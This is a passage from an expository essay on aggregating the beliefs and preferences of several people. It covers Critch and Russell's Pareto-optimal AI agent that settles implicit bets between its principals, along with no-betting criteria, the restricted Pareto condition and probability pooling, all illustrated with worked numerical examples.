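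The imaginary coin ties facts to values. Either the world is as Alice thinks and her wishes are the ones to satisfy, or it is as Bob thinks and his are. Nothing in the example justifies this link, since the colour of a cake is not evidence about who should eat it. Critch suggests that a person who acted as if the link were real might feel that they were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world.

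If the principals have the same beliefs, p₁(h) and p₂(h) are equal for every history and the common factor drops out. The agent then maximises the shared expectation of w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, which is Harsanyi's formula with fixed weights. Critch doesn't say what the starting weights should be. A policy that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, but two countries would be unlikely to agree on such a policy for a shared AI system, since each would compare it with what it could get on its own.

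A planner who averaged Alice's and Bob's beliefs would also learn from the red cake, and might trust Alice's forecasts more afterwards, but would still give their utilities equal weight. Critch and Russell's agent also gives Alice's utility more weight because she was right about the colour.

The same thing happens in the zoning example. Suppose the town tries the new rule, and an agent with equal starting weights sees the effect and then sets the long-run amount of building directly. Like the ex ante planner, this agent wants less building if the rule cuts building and more if the rule increases it. These odd preferences settle a bet between the raters. With fixed equal weights, the agent would choose more building in both cases, because less building would score 1 − 2 = −1.

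### What happens to the principal who loses

In 2018, Desai, Critch and Russell tested a small agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. The agent moved across a grid representing a frozen lake with two goals. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and was certain that every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and thought that one move in five would fail.

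In the first test, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned towards goal 1. Each success multiplied principal 2's weight by 0.8 and left principal 1's unchanged, so by then principal 2's weight relative to principal 1's had fallen to about 17% of its original value. In the second test, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Principal 1 had given that a probability of zero, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and no later evidence could restore it. This is a severe penalty for overconfidence, especially if the agent will make decisions for years.

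The experimenters also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each step. In the first test, principal 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues point out that a principal may then be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell make a similar point about contracts, which can also settle bets implicitly but require the parties to be willing to uphold them after one has lost.

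People may also object to such a policy from the start. In a published review of the paper for the 2018 machine learning conference NIPS, one referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality here, since they often prefer a fairer outcome to an efficient one. This is a reasonable objection to the cake bet, which always leaves one person with nothing.

### Tests for speculative bets

Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and splitting the cake produces 40, so the bet is worth 10 less in total under any single belief. With equal weights, the average gain of 7 that Alice and Bob expect from the bet is the sum of −5 from their average beliefs and values and 12 from the covariance between beliefs and values. These calculations assume that a whole cake is worth the same to both of them.

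Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a test that doesn't need a common scale. It applies to everyone whom the choice affects, and has two conditions:

1. Each of them prefers f to g according to their own belief.
2. There is some single belief under which each of them would still prefer f to g.

The bet meets the first condition but not the second. Alice prefers the bet to half a cake only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob prefers it only if that probability is below one third, so no single probability would make both of them prefer the bet.

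In their example of another deal, a computer scientist, Agnes, needs $1 million to start a company. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success and doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor, Barry, thinks the chance is only 30%, but offers the money in return for half of the $10 million profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would want the deal if they shared either her estimate or his, because it moves a risk to someone more willing to bear it. The deal therefore doesn't depend on their disagreement, and it passes the test.

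Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler also proved that the second condition is equivalent to one about weighted sums. Some common belief makes f better for everyone if and only if, for every way of weighting the people, there is a state in which f gives a higher weighted sum of utilities than g. So a single set of weights can rule out such a belief. With equal weights, the cake bet scores 15 in both states and the split scores 20, so no common belief makes the bet better for everyone. The test requires people's utilities but not their beliefs, which are often harder to find out.

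Under the test, the bet doesn't count as an improvement over the split, but the split doesn't rank above the bet either, because Alice and Bob both prefer the bet.

A more serious weakness is that the single belief can be one that nobody holds. Suppose the robot's instructions also cover a blue cake, which Alice and Bob both consider impossible. If the cake is blue, the robot will bake a second one and give them one each. The bet now passes the test, because both would prefer it if they were sure the cake was blue. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler accept that their definition requires care in choosing which states to include. They defend allowing a belief that nobody holds because, if people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and perhaps all of them are. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, examined a stricter version that closes this loophole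 by requiring everyone to gain under each person's actual belief.

The belief-neutral criterion also closes it, by considering only weighted averages of the beliefs that people hold. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) introduces it with a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who bet $100 on whether a pillow contains natural down. Joe is 90% sure that it does and Bob is 90% sure that it doesn't. To find out, they have to cut the pillow open, and the winner must pay $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they are certain to lose $50. If a planner adds up their money with equal weights, the bet is worse than not betting under every belief.

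By the same reasoning, the criterion ranks splitting the cake above the bet if Alice and Bob have equal weight. A version without fixed weights calls a policy inefficient if, under every weighted average of people's beliefs, some alternative would be better for one person and no worse for anyone else. The alternative can be different for each belief. Under Alice's belief, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. If the robot instead ignores the colour, gives Alice the whole cake with 70% probability, and otherwise splits it, the result is worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27 to Alice and 0.3 × 20 = 6 to Bob. Under a belief of 50%, splitting the cake gives each of them 20 instead of 15. The bet is inefficient under every belief between Alice's and Bob's. The split is efficient under all of them because no policy can produce a total above 40.

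This verdict is stronger than the no-betting test's and needs a stronger premise. Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the planner is sure some of the beliefs are distorted, without knowing which. They therefore ignore what people expect given their own beliefs, and accept that this is paternalistic. They also allow that the economists might bet for fun, in which case the entertainment could be worth the loss of a pillow.

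### The case for allowing the bet

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs*, Duffie (2014) asks when society should try to prevent a bet between two people who know they disagree, if the bet harms no one else. He also asks why a policy should single out beliefs among the many things that affect people's willingness to take risks, and how an enforcement agency could tell a bet from a trade that reduces someone's risk.

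The paper *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* shows that a regulator who meets three conditions must allow everything. First, the regulator never objects to a trade between people with identical beliefs. Second, the regulator doesn't object to several such trades merely because they take place together, provided that they are unrelated. Third, if two unrelated trades are acceptable together, then each is acceptable alone. This is a problem for a regulator who wants to forbid bets consistently, but not for a planner who only has to rank them.

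Critch and Russell have a more practical reason for allowing such bets. They worry that countries that can't agree on a policy for a shared AI system will race to build separate ones and neglect safety. A shared system that offers each country 27 by its own estimate is more attractive than one that offers 20. On this view, an impartial planner's preference for the split matters little, because no such planner is in charge and the countries can walk away. But the argument only covers signing the agreement, and an agreement that leaves one country with nothing may not last.

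The defence is also weaker when the principals act for others, as Nehring's trustees do. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler don't share the view that people are entitled to act on their own beliefs as they are on their own tastes. They can imagine someone arguing for it, but not on behalf of a pension fund that gambles with its members' savings. Governments that share an AI system are in a similar position to the fund.

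Both 2017 papers assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This rules out the simplest objection to the bet, that one side may just be ignorant. If Bob has seen the cake and Alice knows that he has, she should adopt his view of its colour instead of betting against him. Critch suggests that in such a case she might give up some of her weight in return for what he knows. Raters who judge AI responses separately don't usually learn what the others believe, so the assumption doesn't hold for them, and a short conversation might resolve their disagreements.

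Even when the condition holds, the meaning of the remaining disagreement is disputable. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite a well-known result that different information alone can't make rational people with the same prior belief knowingly keep disagreeing. So Alice and Bob must have either started from different priors or made a mistake in reasoning. If they made a mistake, the belief-neutral planner's premise is correct, but if only their priors differ, Nehring's case for letting people act on their own beliefs applies. The planner may be unable to tell which it is.

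The agent also has to find out what the principals believe. Alice can gain by understating her confidence, although another of the NIPS referees thought that the rule would remove the temptation to lie, because a principal gains by supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose Bob reports his belief honestly and Alice says that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is five times Bob's and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.45. Splitting the cake then scores 14 and giving it all to Bob scores 13.5, so the robot splits it. In each cell below, Alice's expected utility comes first, calculated with her true belief, and Bob's second, calculated with his.

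| | Bob reports 90% green | Bob reports 50% green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% red | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% red | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Whatever Bob reports, Alice does better by reporting 50% than by being honest, and the same is true of Bob. If both follow this reasoning, the robot splits the cake and neither gets the bet that both prefer. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that remain to be solved before the theorem can be used in a real negotiation.

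## Respecting unanimity only where people share probabilities

A planner who keeps a single collective belief must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. The simplest way to limit this is to follow people's preferences about outcomes but not their forecasts, as the ex post planner does. The *ex post Pareto principle* requires the planner to prefer one act to another if, in every state, everyone prefers the outcome of the first. The principle doesn't specify which belief the planner should use.

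The economist Peter Hammond defended this position in the early 1980s. In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin 2019), he explained that an ex post planner need not ignore people's probabilities. The planner can combine them directly, by whatever procedure seems best, rather than through people's expected utilities. The planner can also use people's own attitudes to risk, if these seem ethically appropriate. The position fits Hammond's wider view that we should judge acts by their consequences. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome instead applied unanimity to what is good for people, not to what they prefer. These can differ, as when two men both prefer a duel that isn't good for either of them.

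The zoning raters rank the two outcomes in opposite orders, so the ex post principle doesn't apply to their shared preference for response a. A planner can therefore satisfy the principle while preferring either response. With equal weights, the planner's gain from a over b is (2P(E) − 1) × (−0.5). A planner who averages the raters' forecasts sets P(E) at 0.6 and prefers b by 0.1. A planner who trusts an outside study's estimate of 0.2 prefers a by 0.3.

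Unanimity about outcomes doesn't imply Harsanyi's weighted sum either. A planner who cares about equality could add up the square roots of people's utilities and still prefer any outcome that everyone prefers. Mongin and Pivato recover the sum with their other compromise, which keeps the ex post criterion in full and also requires the planner to respect unanimity about risks from a source such as the fair spinner, where everyone's probabilities match. The planner's probabilities for the disputed source can still be unrelated to anyone else's.

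The usual complaint is that such a planner is paternalistic. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) gives the example of a father who can pay for either a three-year degree for each of his two children or an eight-year education for whichever does better in the next school test. Each child measures welfare in years at university and thinks their own chance of winning is one third, so each expects 8/3 years from the contest and prefers the certain three. But the contest always yields eight years in total, compared with six from the two degrees, so an ex post planner who weights the children equally chooses the contest. Many people who would forbid the duel would side with the children here.

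Ceron and Vergopoulos require the planner to share a unanimous preference only if the preferred act also has the better collective outcome in every state. The resulting rule scores each act by γ times its ex ante value plus 1 − γ times its ex post value, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the planner funds both children if γ is above 0.75 and forbids the duel if γ is below about 0.95, so any value in between gives both intuitive answers. In the zoning example, the planner prefers a once γ exceeds one ninth. But unless everyone has essentially the same belief, any γ strictly between 0 and 1 violates both the Pareto principle and statewise dominance. The theory also doesn't explain why γ should be 0.8 rather than 0.5.

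### Outcomes that are themselves uncertain

What the ex post principle requires depends on how far the description of the consequences extends. Suppose a tenant and a landlord both want less building in their town. The tenant expects it to lower rents and the landlord expects it to raise them. The planner must share their preference if the outcome is the amount of building, but can ignore it if the outcome is the level of rents, because their agreement is then spurious.

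Hild objected to Levi's test because a more detailed description of a decision can reverse the group's preference even though no member's own preference has changed. In *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003) raised the same objection against ex post planners in general.

The zoning planner switched from b to a when the outcome changed from the amount of building to the level of rents. Refining the outcome further can reverse the preference again. Suppose the raters care about rents only because rents affect the town's population. Rater 1 values growth at 5 and thinks its chance is 75% if rents are low and 25% if they are high. Rater 2 values growth at −10 and thinks the chances are 37.5% and 62.5%. Low rents are then worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to rater 1 and −0.25 × (−10) = 2.5 to rater 2, as before.

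Both raters thought *a* had a 66% chance of leading to low rents and *b* had a 34% chance. Rater 1 therefore thinks growth has a 58% chance under *a* and 42% under *b*, while rater 2 thinks the chances are 46% and 54%. The averages are 52% and 48%, and the average value of growth is −2.5, so the planner's gain from choosing *a* over *b* is 0.04 × (−2.5) = −0.1.

| What the planner treats as the outcome | Rater 1's gain from a | Rater 2's gain from a | Planner's gain from a |
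|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of building | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Level of rents | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Growth of the town | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

According to *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, almost every ex post rule has this instability, including every Pareto optimal one. If the group's choice between two acts also doesn't depend on what other acts are available, the reversals form an infinite series.

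A defender of ex post aggregation can reply that the three descriptions aren't equally good. A planner who describes outcomes only by the amount of building mistakes a forecast about rents for a value. Learning that the raters want the same thing is a good reason to change the ranking, just as learning a new fact would be. On this view, the planner should keep refining the description until the outcomes are things people care about for their own sake, because then the utilities no longer depend on forecasts.

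The reply works in principle, but a planner may not know when the description is complete. Perhaps rater 2 dislikes growth only because of how it would affect the schools, so the planner's preference for b is provisional.

### The restricted Pareto condition

A planner can follow people's unanimous preferences only on acts whose odds nobody disputes, a middle course between following them on all acts and following them only on outcomes. Gilboa and colleagues call an act a lottery if everyone assigns the same probabilities to the events that determine its outcome. A bet on the fair spinner is a lottery, but response a is not, because the raters disagree about the probability of E. Gilboa and colleagues' *restricted Pareto condition* requires the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is.

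They assume that the planner and all the individuals maximise subjective expected utility, and that any event with positive probability can be divided into smaller ones. They then prove that the condition holds if and only if

p₀ = b₁p₁ + … + bₙpₙ and u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ,

where b₁, …, bₙ add up to one and u₀ may also include a constant.

It isn't surprising that the utilities add up, since the condition is Harsanyi's own, applied to acts that work like his lotteries. What is surprising is that a condition about undisputed odds also constrains the planner's belief about disputed events. Suppose rater 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that a large employer will move to the town, and rater 2 thinks there is an 80% chance. Someone offers a bet that depends on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the bet wins if the zoning rule cuts building. If it lands tails, the bet wins if the employer comes.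 The chance of winning is

- 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 for rater 1, and
- 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 for rater 2.

The raters disagree about the probability of each event but agree that the bet has a 55% chance of winning. Both are therefore indifferent between it and a bet for the same prize on a spinner that is 55% red, so the planner must be indifferent too. This requires the planner's probabilities for the two events to add up to 1.1, as the raters' average probabilities, 0.6 and 0.5, do. A planner who takes 0.6 from the raters and 0.3 for the employer from an outside study breaks the condition, because these add up to 0.9.

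### The two steps of the proof

The proof generalises this example using Aleksei Lyapunov's theorem about measures that can be divided indefinitely. The theorem implies that, for any two events F and G, there is a third event to which each person, and the planner, assigns exactly the average of their own probabilities for F and G. This event has the same probabilities as "F if a fair coin lands heads, G if it lands tails", but we don't have to assume that there is a coin.

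The first step is to show that if everyone gives an event a probability of one half, the planner must too. Suppose the planner gives it more, and prefers outcome x to outcome y. One act yields x if the event happens and y if not, and a second act swaps the outcomes. Everyone thinks both acts offer an even chance of x and y, so everyone is indifferent between them, but the planner prefers the first. The condition rules this out.

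Suppose each person thinks F and G equally likely, though people may disagree about how likely, while the planner thinks G more likely. Take an event whose probability, for each person and for the planner, is the average of the probabilities of G and not-F. Person i gives it a probability of ½pᵢ(G) + ½(1 − pᵢ(F)) = ½. The planner gives it more than ½, which we have just ruled out. So the planner's probability for an event depends only on the list of individual probabilities for it.

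If we average two lists of people's probabilities, the planner's probability for the averaged list is the average of the planner's probabilities for the two original lists. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, the planner's probability must then be a weighted sum of people's probabilities. The sum has no constant term because everyone gives an impossible event a probability of 0. The weights add up to one because everyone gives a certain event a probability of 1.

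The second step shows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Because the weights on beliefs add up to one, the planner shares any probability on which everyone else agrees. Lyapunov's theorem also implies that, for any set of probabilities that add up to one, such as 50%, 30% and 20%, we can divide the states into events to which everyone assigns those probabilities. Each of Harsanyi's lotteries therefore corresponds to an act whose probabilities everyone shares, so his theorem applies.

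Conversely, if the planner's belief and utility are weighted sums of individual beliefs and utilities, the planner agrees with everyone about the odds in a lottery. The planner's expected utility for the lottery is then a weighted sum of individual expected utilities, with the same weights as the planner's utility. So the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is.

### Weights on beliefs and weights on values

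The theorem doesn't require the two sets of weights to match. If rater 1 has weight w in the zoning planner's belief and weight t in the planner's values, the planner's gain from choosing a over b is (1.2w − 0.4)(3t − 2).

| Rater 1's weight on beliefs | Rater 1's weight on values | P(E) | Value of less building over more | Gain from a over b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
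| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | −0.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −2 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |

It can make sense to weight the raters' forecasts differently from their values. If rater 2 is a surveyor, the planner might rely mostly on rater 2's forecast while giving both raters an equal say about what the town should be like. The second row uses these weights, which reverse the planner's preference. The theorem does not specify which weights to use, although the answer depends on them.

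The last row is a dictatorship by rater 1, which also satisfies the condition. Negative weights satisfy it too, because a planner who wants the opposite of what the raters want on average is still indifferent whenever they all are. The theorem also allows negative weights on beliefs, as long as no event gets a negative probability. For example, weights of 1.1 and −0.1 give E a probability of 0.96, which is higher than either rater's. Gilboa and colleagues point out that stronger conditions, adapted from Harsanyi and Mongin, would make all the weights positive.

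They also hoped their theorem would have a political use. If it were impossible to combine everyone's preferences, a party that won by a narrow margin might feel entitled to ignore the minority. Their result takes away that excuse by showing that a compromise is possible. But because a dictator also satisfies the condition, a compromise is obligatory only under the stronger conditions.

When there are many people and few outcomes, the half of the theorem about utilities may not constrain the planner. Brandl notes that if there are at least as many people as outcomes, any utility function the planner might choose will usually match some weighted sum of people's utilities. The half about beliefs is harder to satisfy trivially because there are infinitely many events.

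### Testing a preference against other beliefs

The restricted condition doesn't apply when people disagree about the odds, even if the disagreement doesn't affect what they want. The computer scientist and the investor would both favour their deal on either one's estimate of success, but the deal isn't a lottery because their estimates differ. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Billot and Qu, 2021) proposes a *belief-proof* Pareto condition that limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. Billot and Qu prove that this condition is equivalent to taking separate weighted averages of beliefs and utilities.

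If the reasonable beliefs are the ones people hold and mixtures of these, the condition works like Levi's test, and one direction of the result is easy to check. A planner who takes weighted averages of people's beliefs and values gives each act a weighted average of the expected utilities found by pairing each person's beliefs with each person's values. If every pairing favours f over g, so does the planner. The zoning raters' preference for a fails this condition, as it failed Levi's test.

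Weighted averages improve on Gilboa and colleagues' condition by excluding negative weights, but they still allow one person to have all the weight. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* treats Danan and colleagues' common-taste rule as the extension of these results to people who each hold a range of beliefs.

### Equal weights and a common scale

Brandl removes the freedom to choose weights by requiring a single rule that covers every group. The main axiom, *restricted monotonicity*, applies when a person who had no preferences forms some. Suppose the planner was indifferent between f and g before this change, and the person now favours f. If the person's belief gives the outcomes of f and of g the same odds as the planner's earlier belief did, the planner must now favour f as well.

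An example shows why people's probabilities have to match. Act f yields outcome x in state 1 and y in state 2, and act g yields z in both.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z | Expected utility of f | Expected utility of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Person 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose the planner is indifferent between f and g when only person 1 has preferences. Without the requirement on the odds, the planner would have to prefer f once person 2 also has preferences. But if both people gave state 1 the same probability, anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, both would prefer g.

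Another axiom, *independence of redundant acts*, weakens Arrow's requirement that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. Suppose one act gives two people expected utilities of 1 and 0, a second gives them 0 and 1, and a third gives both α. Under Arrow's requirement, the collective ranking must be the same whether α is 0.01 or 0.99. Brandl's axiom lets a planner rank the third act last if α is near 0 and first if it is near 1, but it still requires the planner to trade off people's utilities in the same way from one group to another.

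Brandl adds four more axioms: the planner has no preferences if nobody else does, no one person can make the planner adopt their belief, small changes in people's preferences cause only small changes in the planner's, and the planner treats everyone alike. With at least three people and four outcomes, only one rule satisfies all six axioms, except when everyone's utilities are identical or exactly opposed. Under this rule, the planner takes the simple average of people's beliefs, rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1, and adds the rescaled utilities.

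Under this rule, the planner in the original zoning question is indifferent. Less building scores 1 for rater 1 and 0 for rater 2, more building scores the reverse, and both outcomes total 1. The planner's forecast no longer affects the result, and neither does the stipulation that rater 2 cares twice as much. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it has two people, two outcomes and opposed utilities. Whether the theorem extends to two people or three outcomes is an open question, but we can still use the formula.

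Adding the lawsuit, which is worth −1 to both raters, can break this indifference because the lawsuit becomes rater 1's worst outcome but not rater 2's.

| | Less building | More building | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater 2, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The planner now prefers b by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, although neither response leads to a lawsuit. Brandl accepts that the rescaling is plausible only if the list of outcomes includes the best and worst that could happen to each person. In Hammond's example of an interpersonal comparison, a rich person could spend a few extra euros on better wine, or a poor mother could spend them on medicine that might save her child. If the list contained only those two outcomes, the rescaled totals would be equal.

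The result also depends on the restriction to matching odds. Brandl contrasts the rule with an ex ante version that adds up people's rescaled expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own belief. That version satisfies the full Pareto principle and ranks a higher by 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 in the original zoning example, but its planner has no single belief.

### Leaving the collective belief open

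Gilboa and colleagues, Billot and Qu, and Brandl all determine the planner's forecast and values together. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object that weighing people's interests is an ethical problem, while forecasting the effects of a zoning rule is a question about evidence, and there is no reason to expect one theorem to answer both. Averaging is only one way to combine forecasts, and it can lose information because people sometimes reach the same probability from different evidence.

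Their solution uses an idea that Henri Poincaré introduced to explain why we can assign odds to a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works. Suppose two people disagree about how wet next year will be. Both will still say there is about a one-half chance that the last digit of next year's rainfall, measured to a hundredth of a millimetre, will be even, unless their probabilities change sharply between nearly equal amounts of rain. As the measurement gets finer, their answers get closer to one half. People with very different beliefs also approach the same odds for any other group of last digits. Pivato and Tchouante call this *almost-objective uncertainty*.

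Their axiom applies only to preferences that persist as the measurement becomes finer. If everyone has such a preference for one series of bets over another, the planner must not have the opposite preference. In the limit, a bet's expected utility depends only on the agreed odds and the utilities of the outcomes, so these preferences don't depend on anyone's forecast. They prove that, as long as everyone ranks some pair of lotteries the same way, the planner satisfies the axiom if and only if the planner's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities with no negative weights. The planner can hold any belief in the broad family for which the digits behave this way. The theorem also covers many people who hold a range of probabilities, however cautious they are.

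Even if both raters gave E a probability of 0.9, a planner who gave it 0.1 would still satisfy the axiom. Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate axiom for people who want to rule this out. It applies when two acts can lead only to the same two outcomes, and everyone, including the planner, agrees which outcome is better. For example, both raters prefer more building to a lawsuit, so the planner must respect any preference they share between bets with only these two results. For people with precise beliefs, this axiom holds exactly when the planner's belief is a weighted average of theirs, and it doesn't restrict how the planner weighs their interests. A planner can adopt either axiom or both.

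Pivato and Tchouante also find that Gilboa and colleagues' condition fixes the planner's belief because it applies whenever the individuals agree about the odds, even if the planner doesn't. If we apply it only when the planner agrees as well, the planner's utility must still be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, but the condition no longer restricts the planner's belief. In the example of the coin and the employer, a planner with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 gives the bet a 45% chance of winning, while both raters give it 55%. Since the planner disagrees, the weaker condition doesn't apply to the bet.

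### What the planner has to know about beliefs

| Approach | Collective utility | Collective belief | Does the planner need to know people's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity about outcomes only | Rises with each person's utility | Open | No, unless the planner chooses to use them |
| Gilboa and colleagues | Weighted sum, possibly with negative weights | Weighted sum, with weights adding up to one | Yes |
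| Billot and Qu | Weighted average | Weighted average | Yes |
| Brandl | Sum of utilities rescaled from 0 to 1 | Simple average | Yes |
| Pivato and Tchouante, bets on fine digits | Weighted sum without negative weights | Open | Only that they belong to a broad family |

A planner who knew people's preferences over all possible acts could work out their beliefs and use any of these rules. Brandl cautions that the probabilities calculated from someone's choices must be the beliefs that actually guided those choices, and this fails if the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world.

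Pivato and Tchouante's approach needs the least information about beliefs, but the planner still has to ask the right questions. To learn what the zoning raters value, a planner could ask them to compare more building for certain with a bet that yields less building if the last digit of the rainfall is even and a lawsuit if it is odd. Rater 1 would be indifferent and rater 2 would prefer more building for certain, whatever they think about E. Their choice between a and b depends on their beliefs about E, so it doesn't separate what they value from what they expect.

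## Combining probabilities when people have different information

Pivato and Tchouante let the planner hold almost any belief about the zoning rule, but a planner who has to choose between the two responses must still settle on one belief. How to do this depends on why people disagree. If rater 1 has read a study that rater 2 hasn't, the planner should find out what is in it. If both have read the same studies and still disagree, neither has information the other lacks, and the planner can only look for a compromise.

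Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that rational people with the same information would assign the same probabilities. On this view, which economists call the Harsanyi doctrine, rational people disagree about facts only because they have different information. His aggregation theorem's assumption of shared probabilities would then hold for rational people who have told each other everything they know.

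In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have learned different things and neither has revealed any evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

To prove this, let C be the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open. In every state in C, the first person's private information must lead to the same probability, q₁, or else q₁ would not be common knowledge. The prior probability of the event given C is an average of these numbers, so it is also q₁. The same argument shows that it equals the second person's probability, q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

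As in the cake example, rational people who still disagree after full discussion must have started from different priors. Savage's axioms allow this, so a planner may face disagreements that come from different information or from different priors.

### The urn

When people assign the same probability to an event but this is not common knowledge, their agreement can badly mislead a planner. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Say 10% of the balls are white. Let E be the event that they draw an even number of white balls, meaning none or two.

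Suppose both people draw white. Each thinks E is true only if the other also drew white, and so gives it a probability of 0.1. A planner who knows how the draws work can infer from the two reports of 0.1 that both balls were white, since someone who had drawn a black ball would have reported 0.9. The planner can therefore be certain that E is true.

| Draws | Person 1's belief | Person 2's belief | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
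|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both white | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Only person 1's is white | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Only person 2's is white | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Neither is white | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **E: an even number** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **1** |

*Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of people's probabilities, here with equal weights. *Geometric pooling* raises each person's probability for a state to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales these products to add up to one across all states. With equal weights, "both white" gets √(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1 before rescaling, and every other pair gets 0 because at least one person has ruled it out. After rescaling, "both white" has a probability of 1.

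Geometric pooling gets this right only if people report their probabilities for all four pairs of draws. If they report only 0.1 for "even" and 0.9 for "odd", it gives 0.1 for "even", the same as the average. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove more generally, in *Geometric Pooling*, that if people share a prior and pool over fully detailed states, geometric pooling gives exactly the belief they would reach by updating on all their evidence together. Each person's evidence removes some states and leaves the rest in their original proportions, so the product keeps only the states that nobody has ruled out. But probabilities this detailed already reveal each person's evidence, and it would be easier to ask for the evidence.

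The urn example is also a counterexample to an attractive weaker version of the Pareto principle. Mongin considered requiring the planner to share a unanimous preference only when people agree on both the probabilities and the values behind it. The two people in the example both want to win a prize and both think E is unlikely, so they would rather bet against E than on it. But the planner should bet on E, because their combined information makes it likely.

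The problem disappears if they hear each other's reports. Each then works out that the other drew white, and both raise their probability for E to 1. Mongin suspected that in more complicated cases no fixed number of such exchanges would always be enough. Exchanging opinions can also reveal nothing. If half the balls were white, each person would give E a probability of 0.5 whatever they drew. Their reports would match, as Aumann's theorem requires, even though they could settle the question by showing each other the balls.

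### Complementary ignorance

Mongin and Pivato use this to object to conditions that rely on shared probabilities. Someone draws a card from a deck with a 49% chance of red, a 49% chance of black and a 2% chance of the single Joker. Alice privately learns that the card isn't black, and Bob privately learns that it isn't red.

| | Red | Joker | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
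| Bob | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

One person knows that a card is not black, and another knows that it is not red. They have the same values and would share any winnings. Each thinks there is a 96% chance that the card is not the Joker, so both prefer to bet that it isn't. Gilboa and colleagues' restricted Pareto condition therefore applies, and it requires the planner to bet against the Joker. But a card that is neither black nor red must be the Joker. Mongin and Pivato call this situation *complementary ignorance*, because each person has the information that the other lacks.

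Their preference also passes Levi's test, because each person would keep it after adopting the other's probabilities. Danan and colleagues' common-taste rule fails in the same way as the restricted condition.

One reply is that linear pooling is meant for prior beliefs. The planner could average Alice's and Bob's priors, infer from their current probabilities that the card is the Joker, and update to certainty. Mongin and Pivato answer that the inference alone produces this certainty and the averaging adds nothing. They also doubt that a planner can find anyone's pure priors, because the beliefs people bring to a public decision already reflect what they have learnt. Their ex post rule leaves the planner's belief open, so it allows the right answer but doesn't determine it.

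The restricted condition is easier to defend if it is applied only after people have shared their information, but Dietrich shows why this may not be enough. Suppose everyone thinks that Brexit will harm the British economy. Some think so because they believe that government advisers predicted harm and are reliable. Others think so because they believe that the advisers denied any harm and are wrong. Dietrich calls a preference *indirectly spurious* when it is based on agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs like these. This can happen even when nobody has private information.

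### Learning before or after pooling

Dietrich's main argument against linear pooling concerns what happens when everyone receives the same news. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the bypass will bring visitors, Paul thinks there is a 0.2 chance, and they commission a traffic study. Both think the study has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the road will bring visitors, and a 20% chance if it won't. A favourable result is therefore four times as likely if the road will bring visitors, so it multiplies each person's odds that it will by 4.

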